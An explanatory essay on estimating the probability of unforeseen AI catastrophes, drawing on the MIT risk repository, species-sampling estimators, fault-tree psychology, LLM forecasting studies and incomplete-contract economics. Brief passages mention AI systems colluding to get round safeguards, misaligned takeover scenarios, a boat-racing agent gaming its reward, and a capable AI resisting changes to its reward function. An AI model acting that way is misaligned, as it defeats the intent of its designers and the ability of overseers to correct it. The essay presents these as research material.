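The project's current overview, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, counts more than 1,700 risks from 74 frameworks. The compilers record a risk separately for each framework that lists it, so "privacy" has many entries, and the total would keep growing as frameworks were added even if nobody had a new idea. The latest frameworks contributed slightly more entries on average than the first 43 did, but this need not mean that people are still thinking of new risks at the same rate.

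The number of subdomains, however, grew from 23 in the first version to 24 in the April 2025 version. The new subdomain was multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, for example by colluding to get round safeguards. The December 2025 version added no more subdomains.

These figures allow a small test of the Good–Turing estimator. In the first version, the compilers could sort risks from 41 of the 43 frameworks, which mentioned subdomains roughly 320 times. Only one subdomain, the welfare and rights of AI systems, appeared in only one framework. The estimator thus gives a probability of about 1/320, or 0.003, that the next mention would be of a new subdomain. Per framework, it predicts 1/41 of a new subdomain, or about half of one in the next 22 frameworks, and one appeared. By April 2025, two frameworks covered AI welfare and three covered multi-agent risks,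 so every subdomain appeared in more than one framework. The estimator then predicted no new subdomains, and the next nine frameworks contained none.

The predictions did well, although one new subdomain is hardly enough evidence to judge them. The answer depends on what counts as a species. The missing mass is now zero if we count subdomains, but 1 if we count separate entries, because each entry comes from exactly one framework. The forecaster could defend almost any value of τ by choosing categories of the right size.

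### Why frameworks are not butterflies

The compilers decided how finely to divide the subdomains. They started with a 2022 framework for language models by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, partly because it was one of the most comprehensive, and changed it whenever a risk did not fit. The risks that did not fit included failures of AI safety, attacks on AI systems and races between developers. They created a domain for AI safety and system failures, which now holds about a quarter of all the risks. If they had kept broader categories, they might never have recorded a new category.

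A broad category can also hide a new idea. One framework added in December 2025 lists gradual loss of control as one of six catastrophic risks. This is close to the scenario the forecaster had missed, but the compilers did not need a new subdomain for it because they already had one called "loss of human agency and autonomy".

People who write AI risk frameworks also read and copy earlier ones, whereas the species of each butterfly the ecologist catches doesn't depend on her earlier catches. At least 20 of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version are narrative reviews of existing literature, and two frameworks by Weidinger and colleagues, from 2021 and 2022, cover the same 13 subdomains. Copying lowers the estimate even though nobody has searched more widely. If the ecologist had accidentally duplicated the records of two of the three species she had seen only once, she would have 22 records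 and only one species recorded once, and her estimate would drop from 0.15 to 0.045.

The way the compilers found frameworks adds to the problem. They found 13 of the first 43 by following citations to and from frameworks they already had, and nine by asking experts, including people who had written those frameworks. They also excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk, but someone who thinks of a new danger may well write only about that one. These choices make the frameworks a poor sample for estimating how many risks are still missing, though they suit a catalogue of established risks.

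When the ecologist estimates the missing mass, she estimates how often she will meet new species in the meadow. Even with a perfect sample, the same calculation for AI risks would estimate how often authors will mention new categories, not how likely those risks are to occur. Slattery and colleagues state that their database does not convey how likely the risks are or how much harm they would do.

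A survey of 272 experts shows that the number of times a risk is mentioned is a poor guide to its severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts placed competitive dynamics, meaning races between AI developers or states, among the five risks with the most severe expected harms. Only 21 per cent of the frameworks in the April 2025 version mentioned it, and it accounted for about 1 per cent of the entries. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63 per cent of the frameworks but was not among the five. The experts gave 18 of the 24 subdomains at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, within five years if nobody took further precautions. The survey asked only about those 24 subdomains, so it can't be used to estimate how much probability a forecaster should give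 to a 25th.

### Stanford's argument from the history of science

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford uses a different record, the history of scientific theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it explains the evidence better than every rival they have considered. This method reliably finds the truth only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argues that it repeatedly was not. Scientists overlooked alternatives that the evidence of the time supported just as well, and their successors later accepted some of them. We should therefore expect that today's scientists are overlooking some too.

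One of Stanford's main examples is heredity. Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the child. Francis Galton later suggested that parent and child resemble each other because both develop from the same stock of hereditary material. According to Stanford, Darwin never conceived of this idea, rather than considering and rejecting it.

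Older arguments from the history of science were based on the many successful theories that turned out to be false. Stanford's argument is about how well theorists can think of all the serious possibilities, so it applies directly to the forecaster's list.

The main reply is that scientists today are in a much better position than their predecessors. Ludwig Fahrbach's *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change* (2011) gives a version based on sampling. The volume of scientific work has doubled every 15 to 20 years, so scientists have done most of it within living memory. Most of the famous abandoned theories are older than that, and the best theories of recent decades have survived a great deal of testing. If we weight history by the amount of work done, scientific theories look far more stable.

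*Unconceived Alternatives and Conservatism in Science* (Stanford, 2015) answers this kind of reply by arguing that professional careers, peer review and large public grants encourage scientists to work on problems their colleagues already recognise. A larger number of scientists may therefore explore a narrower range of theories. Papers that take the same theory for granted are not independent searches for an alternative, so this is another case of the copying problem.

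Fahrbach's reply may well succeed for the best-established parts of physics and chemistry, but it doesn't help AI forecasters much. More than nine in ten of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues included appeared after 2020, so the field has had no long period of stability. However, a forecaster's scenarios don't have to be right in every detail. A scientific theory can fail because it gets the mechanism wrong, whereas "takeover by a single misaligned system" covers many mechanisms. Stanford's argument gives her a good reason to set τ above zero, but it doesn't give a value for τ, and the failure rate of detailed theories would probably be too high an estimate for categories as broad as hers.

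### Ord's figures for unforeseen risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the probability of various existential catastrophes, meaning events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, over the following hundred years. His estimates were 1 in 10 for AI not aligned with human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" risks from human activity and 1 in 50 for "other" risks from human activity. His estimate for all sources combined was 1 in 6.

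Ord was right to keep the last two categories apart. "Other" covers dangers that somebody has already described but that Ord did not estimate separately. Only "unforeseen", about a fifth of the total, corresponds to a catch-all hypothesis. Because it is a probability of catastrophe, it corresponds to qτ, the catastrophic part of the catch-all, rather than τ itself. The forecaster would match Ord's estimate by keeping τ at 0.10 and supposing that a third of the outcomes she had not thought of would be catastrophic.

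Ord did not derive the figure from a formula. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, so the figure for unforeseen risks could be anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10.

The United States built nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists took almost 40 years to realise that a nuclear war might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks out sunlight and crops fail. This suggests that serious dangers can go unnoticed for decades, even when the technology behind them already exists. But people had also feared that nuclear war would destroy humanity in ways that now seem implausible. Some newly discovered risks turn out to be minor or nonexistent, so a forecaster who counts only the discoveries will set τ too high.

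Species sampling has no equivalent of this correction, because a caught butterfly certainly exists, while a new scenario in a catalogue is only a hypothesis. To learn from the record, the forecaster needs to know how much probability each new scenario still deserved after people had examined it carefully.

People seem able to predict some dangers that depend on future inventions. They identified the risks from advanced AI, nanotechnology and many engineered diseases by thinking about technology that did not yet exist. These examples count against one view in the discussion, which was that people can look for overlooked dangers in existing technology but can do little to predict those from future technology. If searching does help, the probability of unforeseen catastrophe depends partly on how hard people look. Forecasters who stop searching because they assume society will find the remaining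 risks in time make that assumption less likely to be true.

### Scenarios for underwriters

To organise the search, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose dividing possible AI catastrophes into three groups: those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that "God alone knows". In their model, events move only towards the first group. Writing a scenario moves an event from unknown to imagined, and the event moves to observed if it happens.

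They take their inspiration from a United States programme that requires insurers to estimate their losses from invented terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. The scenario gives the date and time, the amounts of explosive and caesium, and the wind direction. Nothing like it has happened, but the detail lets an insurer work out which of its customers would make claims.

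Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in repeated rounds.

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including the decisions that could have prevented it.
2. Underwriters, who estimate risks for insurers, judge how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also revise their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts again with a new one.

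The model treats catastrophes as sudden jumps in losses that arrive at random. If catastrophe k happens λₖ times a year on average and costs ξₖ each time, its expected annual loss is λₖξₖ. The agency adds these figures up over all the observed and imagined catastrophes:

expected annual loss = Σ λₖξₖ (observed) + Σ λₖξₖ (imagined).

The method uses stories, the underwriters' judgments and records of real events to estimate how often catastrophes will occur, how much they will cost, and how uncertain the total is. It excludes slow, continuous harm by design, so it would be poorly suited to a gradual loss of human influence.

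Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who does not speculate systematically and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. She underestimates the expected loss from each catastrophe k by (1 − π)λₖξₖ. Suppose an attack on the power grid happens once every 50 years on average and costs $50 billion. The expected annual loss is $1 billion, and if π is 0.25, she misses $750 million of it. If she gradually improves without help, organised speculation helps most in the early rounds.

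The comparison assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check this for events that have never happened, and they also consider what happens when frightened underwriters give inflated estimates. A detailed scenario helps an insurer estimate losses, which is all that the terrorism exercise in Atlanta asks for, but the probability that a bomb will go off at exactly that corner and time is practically zero. An underwriter who has to supply a frequency must first decide how wide a range of attacks the scenario represents, so the answer again depends on where somebody draws the boundaries of a category.

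The method never estimates the third group. Carpenter and colleagues leave it out because neither analyst can detect it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But it greatly affects total risk, and they note that analysts who speculate a lot may become overconfident and underestimate what they have missed. The method's total covers only the catastrophes that somebody has described, so the forecaster would still have to add an allowance for the rest.

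Their procedure could nevertheless help her choose τ if she recorded how much probability each round added. Suppose she asks three groups in turn to propose outcomes missing from her list, without letting any group see the others' suggestions. She then gives a total of 0.06 to the first group's new outcomes, 0.03 to those that only the second group added, and 0.015 to those that only the third added. If the amounts kept halving, all further rounds together would add 0.015. If the third group had instead added 0.06, she would have no reason to think that little probability was still missing.

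This avoids several of the problems with the MIT repository, because the groups do not copy one another and she weighs their ideas by probability instead of counting them. But it can only reveal outcomes that people can think of today when asked, so the 0.015 is better evidence for a minimum value of τ than for τ itself.

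## How people judge the category "everything else"

A forecaster who bases τ on a catalogue of risks or a brainstorming session still has to judge how probable "something else" is. Psychologists found in the 1970s that people's judgments of this probability depend heavily on which other possibilities are listed.

### The car that would not start

Engineers estimate the risks of complex systems with fault trees, diagrams that branch from a failure into its possible causes. These estimates are unreliable if the tree leaves out important causes. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together.

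In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment, which they had published two years earlier, that tested whether people notice when branches are missing from a tree of possible causes. They showed 93 people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, and a seventh for "all other problems". The participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two smaller groups of students did the same with three branches removed from the tree. The experimenters warned everyone that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

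Removing a branch from a tree diagram of causes doesn't change how often cars break down. People who saw the full tree gave 0.195 to the starting system, 0.144 to ignition, 0.051 to mischief and 0.078 to "other". A group whose tree lacked the three named branches should therefore have given "other" the sum of all four, 0.468, but they gave it 0.140.

| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | "Other" | What "other" should have been | Share of the missing probability that reached "other" |
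|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 0.140 | 0.468 | 16% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 0.227 | 0.611 | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 0.215 | 0.441 | 41% |

The students gave the rest of the missing probability to the branches they could see. In the first group, the shares of battery, fuel and engine each grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, so the ratios between them hardly changed. Like the people in the urn experiments, these students preserved the ratios between the listed options but gave too little probability to what was not on the list.

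The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and the right-hand columns compare them with 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved more than twice as much of the missing probability to "other" as students did with the same tree, although the groups were small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still adjusted too little.

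In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A short list can therefore lower people's estimate of the total as well as the share they give to "other".

The figures in the "should have been" column come from other people's judgments, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups' judgments were inconsistent, but not that the people with the full tree were right.

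### Disagreement about the cause

Slovic and colleagues attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come easily to mind. People did not think of ignition faults because nothing in the diagram reminded them of those faults.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested this explanation against two others, ambiguity and credibility. If the categories are ambiguous, someone who can't find a branch for starter faults may count them under "battery". If the tree is credible, she may assume that it includes everything important and sensibly infer that "other" is small. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible their cover story was and separately observed people coming up with causes of the fault.

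Each explanation suggests a different remedy for AI forecasts. Prompts to search for more scenarios would help with availability, and clearer definitions would help with ambiguity. If readers trust a list too much, its author should explain how she compiled it and what she left out.

### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. When someone compares hypotheses A and B, her judged probability for A is

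P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support for a hypothesis, is how strong the evidence for it seems to her. In judging whether Jim studies engineering, for example, she might go by how closely he resembles her idea of an engineering student.

A description can be packed, such as "homicide", or unpacked, such as "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". Both cover the same deaths. The theory assumes that

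s(homicide) ≤ s(acquaintance or stranger) ≤ s(acquaintance) + s(stranger).

Brenner and Koehler write that unpacking a hypothesis into its components makes it seem better supported. Rottenstreich and Tversky found in 1997 that people gave homicide a higher probability when its description listed its components. Their theory also implies that when people judge the parts one at a time, the probabilities can add up to more than the one they give the whole, which psychologists call subadditivity.

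One experiment tested the theory on 32 men experienced in planning searches for missing people. In assigning probabilities for a fictional case, some first considered five ways the missing person could have left the search area, while others first considered possibilities within it. Those who started with the five ways out gave a higher probability that the person had left. Most participants also gave the individual scenarios probabilities that added up to more than the probability they gave the whole.

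*Probability Judgment in Medicine*, by Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, found that physicians given short descriptions of patients also tended to discount possibilities that the question did not specify. "All other problems" names none of the possibilities it covers, which would explain why it gets so little probability.

### Too little for "other", too much for the stories

Suppose the forecaster would give 0.06 to the gradual loss of influence and 0.04 to "something else" if she saw a full list. If nobody has mentioned the gradual loss of influence, her catch-all should include both, making τ 0.10. But if she is like the students who saw the first pruned tree, she adds only 16 per cent of the missing 0.06 to the catch-all and sets τ at about 0.05.

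The other 0.95 goes to the outcomes she can see, giving 0.76 for a good outcome, 0.114 for takeover and 0.076 for misuse. If 80 per cent of the catch-all is catastrophic, her total risk is 0.19 + 0.04 = 0.23, when it should be 0.26. If none of the catch-all were catastrophic, the same mistake would raise her total from 0.18 to 0.19.

A long list of catastrophes can inflate her total much more. Suppose that in her original forecast, which had no catch-all, "catastrophe" has a support of 20 in her mind and "no catastrophe" has 80. Her total risk is 20/100 = 0.20. A colleague then replaces "catastrophe" with five detailed stories, three about takeover and two about misuse. Their combined support is 30, so her total rises to 30/110, or about 0.27. She has no new evidence, and her original categories already covered all five stories.

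The effect depends on which side she unpacks. If she also described the good outcomes in detail, and their support rose by half as well, from 80 to 120, her total would return to 30/150 = 0.20. Lists of AI risks unpack only the bad outcomes.

Vivid stories probably make this worse. Slovic and colleagues report that Americans judged homicide to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed roughly 11 times as many people. They warn that merely discussing a remote hazard can make it seem more likely, whatever the evidence indicates. This is why leading recombinant DNA researchers regretted publicising the hypothetical dangers of their work.

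The forecaster may be right to raise her total after reading the stories, because one of them may remind her of a route to catastrophe that her 0.20 had left out. Similarly, the people who saw the full fault tree may have given better answers because the branches reminded them of real causes, or inflated answers because each branch came with its own list of details. As with the gradual loss of influence, the forecaster has to check whether her old categories already covered each story.

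A forecaster can also make both errors in one forecast by describing ten catastrophes at length and adding a single line for "other". We have no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

### AI forecasters

Asking an AI system may not avoid these errors. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, describe the best systems as competitive with expert humans, but they found that such systems often give contradictory answers to related questions. They asked one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 about sets of three or more outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen. The probabilities in each set should have added up to 1, but the average squared error of the sum was 0.22, which corresponds to missing 1 by about 0.47.

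*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that earlier models broke the rules of probability in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Not every model shows this resemblance. In a test reported in *Beyond Calibration* (2026), two models gave a separate probability that each of three mutually exclusive labels applied. The probabilities from a model called Jev added up to 1.14 on average, erring in the direction support theory predicts for people, but those from Qwen3.8-27B added up to only 0.71. A forecaster who corrected both models for human-like subadditivity would make Qwen's answers worse.

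Wording affects models' forecasts too. In an example from *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 3 per cent chance that direct conflict between India and Pakistan would cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027. It gave 10 per cent when the question was whether the death toll would "reach four figures".

Asking related questions together makes some models' probabilities more consistent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B about 14 events describing the next day's return on a stock. They measured inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. Asking about each event alongside its complement (the event not happening) reduced this profit, but pairing events that were only loosely related increased it. Asking about all 14 at once almost eliminated it. However,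 *Beyond Calibration* reports that asking ten questions in one request made no difference to Jev's consistency between statements and their negations, so the result may not carry over to other models.

Consistent answers can still be inaccurate. Yuan and colleagues used the Brier score to compare several ways of repairing the GPT-5.1 system's forecasts. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not).

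| Repair | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Reduction in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Move the probabilities to the nearest consistent set | −2.8% | 100% |
| Ask an untrained model to reconcile them | +4.0% | 100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | 42–53% |
| Train a model to reconcile them using the forecaster's reasoning | −9.3% | 83–86% |

Removing the written reasoning from the last method reduced the improvement from 9.3 to 2.7 per cent. It seems the reasons behind two conflicting probabilities often help show which one is wrong, and arithmetic alone cannot do that.

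In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked models for several candidate estimates instead of one. Asking them to weight the candidates raised three measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. For questions with three exhaustive options, generating all the probabilities together and scaling them to add up to 1 brought no confirmed gain in accuracy.

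The lists in these tests were complete by design, so the results don't show whether an AI system would leave enough probability for outcomes missing from a list. Scaling the answers to add up to 1 would not correct for leaving too little. In the fault-tree experiment, the students made their answers add up to 100, as the experimenters had asked, but still gave "other" far too little.

### What might help

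A simple precaution is to ask for total risk before showing anyone a list, because in the second fault-tree experiment the list people saw changed their judgment of the total. But neither Slovic and colleagues nor the teams who tested AI systems checked whether asking for the total first makes the estimate more accurate. A forecaster who answers without a list relies on whichever catastrophes she happens to remember.

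Checking whether people's probabilities for an event and its complement add up to 1 is less useful than it sounds, because support theory predicts that the sum will be 1 regardless of how people arrived at the probabilities. The forecaster would say 0.20 for catastrophe and 0.80 for no catastrophe before the colleague's stories, then 0.27 and 0.73 afterwards, and she would pass the check both times. Similarly, the AI model Jev gave fairly consistent probabilities for statements and their negations but violated other rules of probability by more.

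Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities has better support as a remedy. Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity was less pronounced when people judged frequencies. But it can't be a complete remedy, because the fault-tree experiment already asked for the number of failures in every 100. Warning people that the list is incomplete is not enough either, since the participants in that experiment were warned.

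Good evidence shows that people answer packed and unpacked questions differently, but there is much less evidence about which answer to use. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that doctors might make better decisions if they knew about the discrepancy. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it. Averaging the two answers would be arbitrary without evidence that their errors are about equal.

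The forecaster can still use the comparison to find out what she has missed. She could ask one group of colleagues for the probability of "catastrophe" and another for the probabilities of the five stories, with the good outcomes described in as much detail. If the second group's total is higher, she should ask its members which story the first group would have overlooked. She should add any story they name to her list, with its own probability. If they can't name one, the stories give her no reason to raise her 0.20.

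## Incomplete-contract models and planning for gaps

The forecaster still has no reliable value for τ, the probability she gives to "something else", but some decisions do not require one. People who sign contracts know that something they have not thought of may happen, but they seldom estimate its probability. Instead, they often agree on who will decide what to do if it happens. Economists call an agreement that does not cover every contingency an incomplete contract.

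### Why contracts leave gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but neither side expects the farmer to deliver if a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

A contract may leave out hurricanes because nobody thought of them. People also leave gaps on purpose, because thinking through every case and writing it down takes time and money. They may omit a term because it depends on a fact that both sides can see but neither could prove in court, such as how carefully a builder worked. They may leave a question open because they expect to know more later. Or one side may have noticed the gap and kept quiet, like the low-cost contractors in Francetich and Schipper's model.

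Only the overlooked hurricane is a case of unawareness. But in every case, the parties may face a decision that the contract does not settle, and they can prepare for it without knowing what it will be about.

### The power plant and the coal mine

In 1983 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart were trying to explain why one company would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, a revised version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) recalls that they came to see the critical question as who has the right to decide about whatever the contract leaves out. They called this right the residual control right and concluded that ownership consists of having it. For example, the owner of a mine may use it in any way that no contract rules out. Hart later developed the theory with John Moore.

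Hart's example is a power plant that could locate next to a coal mine. The two companies sign a long-term contract for the price, quantity and quality of the coal. The plant needs pure coal, but nobody can list every impurity that might matter. Ten years later, the problem turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract allows the mine to supply it.

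Suppose low-ash coal is worth 40 more to the plant and costs the mine 10 more to produce, so switching to it would create a gain of 30. The mine's owner has the residual control right over which coal to dig. The plant cannot cheaply get coal elsewhere, so the owner can demand a high price for switching, a problem economists call hold-up. If they split the gain equally, the plant keeps 15.

The plant's managers can foresee hold-up without foreseeing ash. Building midway between several mines would add 12 to their transport costs but let them buy low-ash coal at cost. That would leave them with 18 instead of 15, so they build there. The two companies together are 12 worse off than if the plant stood next to the mine.

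If the plant buys the mine first, its managers can order low-ash coal themselves, so they build next door and keep the whole gain of 30. But suppose the mine's former owner, now an employee, could find a way to save 8 with effort that costs her 5. She would have kept the whole 8 as the owner, but now she needs her boss's permission. If he takes half of the saving, she gets only 4 and does not try. This loses 3, which is less than the 12 that the purchase saves, so the plant should own the mine. If her idea would have saved 40 and cost her 25, the purchase would have lost 15, and the companies should have stayed separate.

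In this model the companies always end up with the right coal, because both can see the gap once it appears and they bargain until they close it. The losses come from decisions they make earlier because they fear that bargaining. Control should therefore go to the side whose earlier decisions matter more.

Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny applied the same reasoning to prisons in 1997. Government contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene and health care in detail, but leave large gaps about the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards. A government that owned the prison could forbid this, but private companies have more reason to look for better methods. The three economists concluded that the case for private prisons is weak where violence is the main danger, as in maximum-security prisons, and stronger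 for halfway houses.

### Contracts about payoffs

If the plant's managers can foresee hold-up, they already have some idea of how much money is at stake. Maskin and Tirole argued in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that this may be enough. People who cannot describe future events can still write a contract about the payoffs those events might bring, and fill in the physical details later. Under certain assumptions, they do as well as if they had foreseen everything.

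In their simplest case, a buyer will need one particular good next year, but neither she nor the seller can describe it yet. It will be worth 100 to her, and anything else will be worth nothing. They agree that he will name a good next year, and that she will either accept it and pay 100 or reject it and pay nothing. He earns money only if he names the right good, so he names it. She makes no profit from the trade itself, but he can pay her a share of the expected gain when they sign the contract.

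Usually at least one side has a reason to lie about payoffs, so the contract needs a procedure that makes lying unprofitable. Hart describes one for the coal mine, whose manager receives a payment that rises with her costs. The plant's owner knows those costs but cannot prove them to a court.

1. The manager states her cost. Suppose she says 60 when it is really 50.
2. The plant's owner can accept this or challenge it with a figure of his own, in this case 50. If he challenges, she pays a large fine to a third party.
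3. She then chooses whether to supply coal at the midpoint, 55. She would gain 5, so she supplies it. This proves that she lied, and the plant's owner receives the fine.
4. If her cost had really been 60, she would have lost 5 by supplying the coal, so she would have refused. The plant's owner would then have paid a large fine for a false challenge.

A manager who can work this out in advance tells the truth, and nobody pays a fine.

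Maskin and Tirole's theorem assumes that both sides can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs, that both learn what has happened once it happens, and that the ideal contract does not have to distinguish between events that leave both sides' preferences the same. Maskin and Tirole show how the last assumption can fail with the example of a worker who makes a widget. The widget comes out blue if the worker tries hard and red otherwise, and nobody cares about the colour. An employer who had foreseen the colours could reward effort by paying only for blue widgets, without exposing the worker to bad luck, but one who had not would have to pay according to quality, which depends partly on luck.

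The basic theorem also requires both sides to commit not to renegotiate, since they would otherwise be tempted to cancel the fines that keep them honest. Maskin and Tirole suggest a clause that lets either side collect a large penalty from the other by producing evidence of a second contract. They also prove that in the kinds of model economists typically use, the result holds even if the sides can renegotiate, provided both are at least slightly risk-averse and the penalties can be large.

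They objected that economists had assumed people were too limited to describe future events but rational enough to calculate what those events would be worth to them. They did not deny that gaps matter in practice.

### Do people use such contracts?

Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model in which gaps do cause losses. According to Hart, the model works only if both sides are indifferent to risk, cannot involve third parties, and can renegotiate at any time. Hart does not feel "very comfortable" with these assumptions, and gives more weight to the fact that no known contract used Maskin and Tirole's procedure eighteen years after their article. Hart attributes this to people not being fully rational. Hart also concedes in the lecture that economists have no widely accepted theory of incomplete contracts and may never have one.

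Experiments partly support this explanation. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2016) tested a procedure of this type and found that participants often lied, even when buyer and seller both knew exactly what the good was worth. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) traced much of the trouble to the large fines. People retaliated against partners who had challenged them, even when the challenge was justified.

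However, *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) introduces a two-stage procedure that still works when the two sides have slightly different information. It produced more truth-telling than several earlier procedures, and participants were willing to use it when given the choice. Irrationality may therefore be less of an obstacle than Hart thought.

These experiments tested whether people honestly report values they know. A forecaster must first ask whether anyone can foresee the payoffs of events they have not conceived. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, thought it inappropriate to assume that people can, though they suspected that dropping the assumption would change little. The assumption is reasonable for coal, because the plant's managers know roughly what coal costs and what electricity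 sells for. Nobody has comparable experience with unimagined outcomes of advanced AI. The forecaster can at most hope to put rough limits on how good or bad those outcomes might be.

### What a wish for flexibility reveals

A person's choices may reveal that she expects something even if she cannot say what. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options from which a person will pick one later. Suppose she has to book a restaurant a week ahead. One serves only fish, one only steak, and one both. If she were sure she would want fish, the restaurant with both would be no better for her than the one with only fish. If she prefers the restaurant with both to each of the others, she must think she could end up wanting either.

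Kreps proved that, given certain axioms, a person like this acts as if she had a private list of possible states. She expects to pick the best available option in each state, and values a menu by adding up the results:

value of a menu = Σₕ (the highest U(b, h) among the options b on the menu),

where U(b, h) is how much she would value option b in state h. If fish is worth 3 and steak 1 in one state, and the other way round in the second, each of the single-dish restaurants is worth 4 to her and the one with both is worth 6.

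Ordinary uncertainty about her appetite would also explain this choice. As Dekel and colleagues explain, Kreps's later work separates such uncertainty from unforeseen contingencies by letting a person make plans that depend on the contingencies she can foresee. A government, for example, could decide today how it would respond to signs of a takeover and to signs of misuse. If it thought its list of contingencies was complete and precise, it would lose nothing by committing to that plan. So if it is willing to give something up to stay free to depart from the plan, it is acting as if it expects something its list does not capture.

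But its choices do not reveal how probable it thinks this is. A government that would pay up to 3 to keep a plan open might expect a loss of 30 with probability 0.1 or a loss of 300 with probability 0.01. An observer also cannot tell how many states are on its private list. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who faces three options and prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Two different lists of three states explain her choices equally well, and so does a list that combines all six.

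In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver (2013) get further by comparing the flexibility a person asks for with what she later chooses. If the two match, she anticipated her own choices correctly, and her probabilities for the private states can be recovered. If she sees no value in having a vegetarian dish on the menu but later sometimes orders one, she had completely overlooked a state. This method works for repeated choices like meals, but advanced AI will arrive only once, and by the time anyone could make the comparison, it would be too late to help with the forecast.

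### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the economics of contracts to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In reinforcement learning, designers train a system with a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game. The system learned to score highly by circling the same targets without finishing the race.

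Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that mistakes like this are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Designers cannot think of every situation, covering all the ones they can think of would take too much effort, and they do not know how to express some goals in a form a system can learn from. They may also release a system with a rough reward function because they plan to improve it later.

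Several results about contracts also apply to designing rewards for AI systems. A school that pays teachers according to test scores may get less of what it can't measure, such as creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less than they could because they can't reliably reward courtesy to other drivers. When a contract is renegotiated, a worker can demand compensation for accepting new terms. A sufficiently capable AI system might likewise resist a change to its reward function unless its designers had planned for that from the start.

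"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" takes its main proposal from legal scholars, who point out that courts and customs fill many of the gaps in human contracts. In an example the paper borrows, designers reward a robot only for moving boxes across a room, and it knocks over a vase that appears in its path. A human mover with an equally short contract would walk around the vase. She knows that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed, so her contract in effect includes an unwritten term about vases.

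They want AI systems to predict what a community would judge to be wrong in a given situation and count that judgment as a cost, rather than follow a programmed rule about vases. If the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need, for example, the mover should perhaps let the vase break, unless it is sacred to those patients. Predicting a community's judgment differs from learning what one person prefers, because a community's norms emerge from how its members treat one another.

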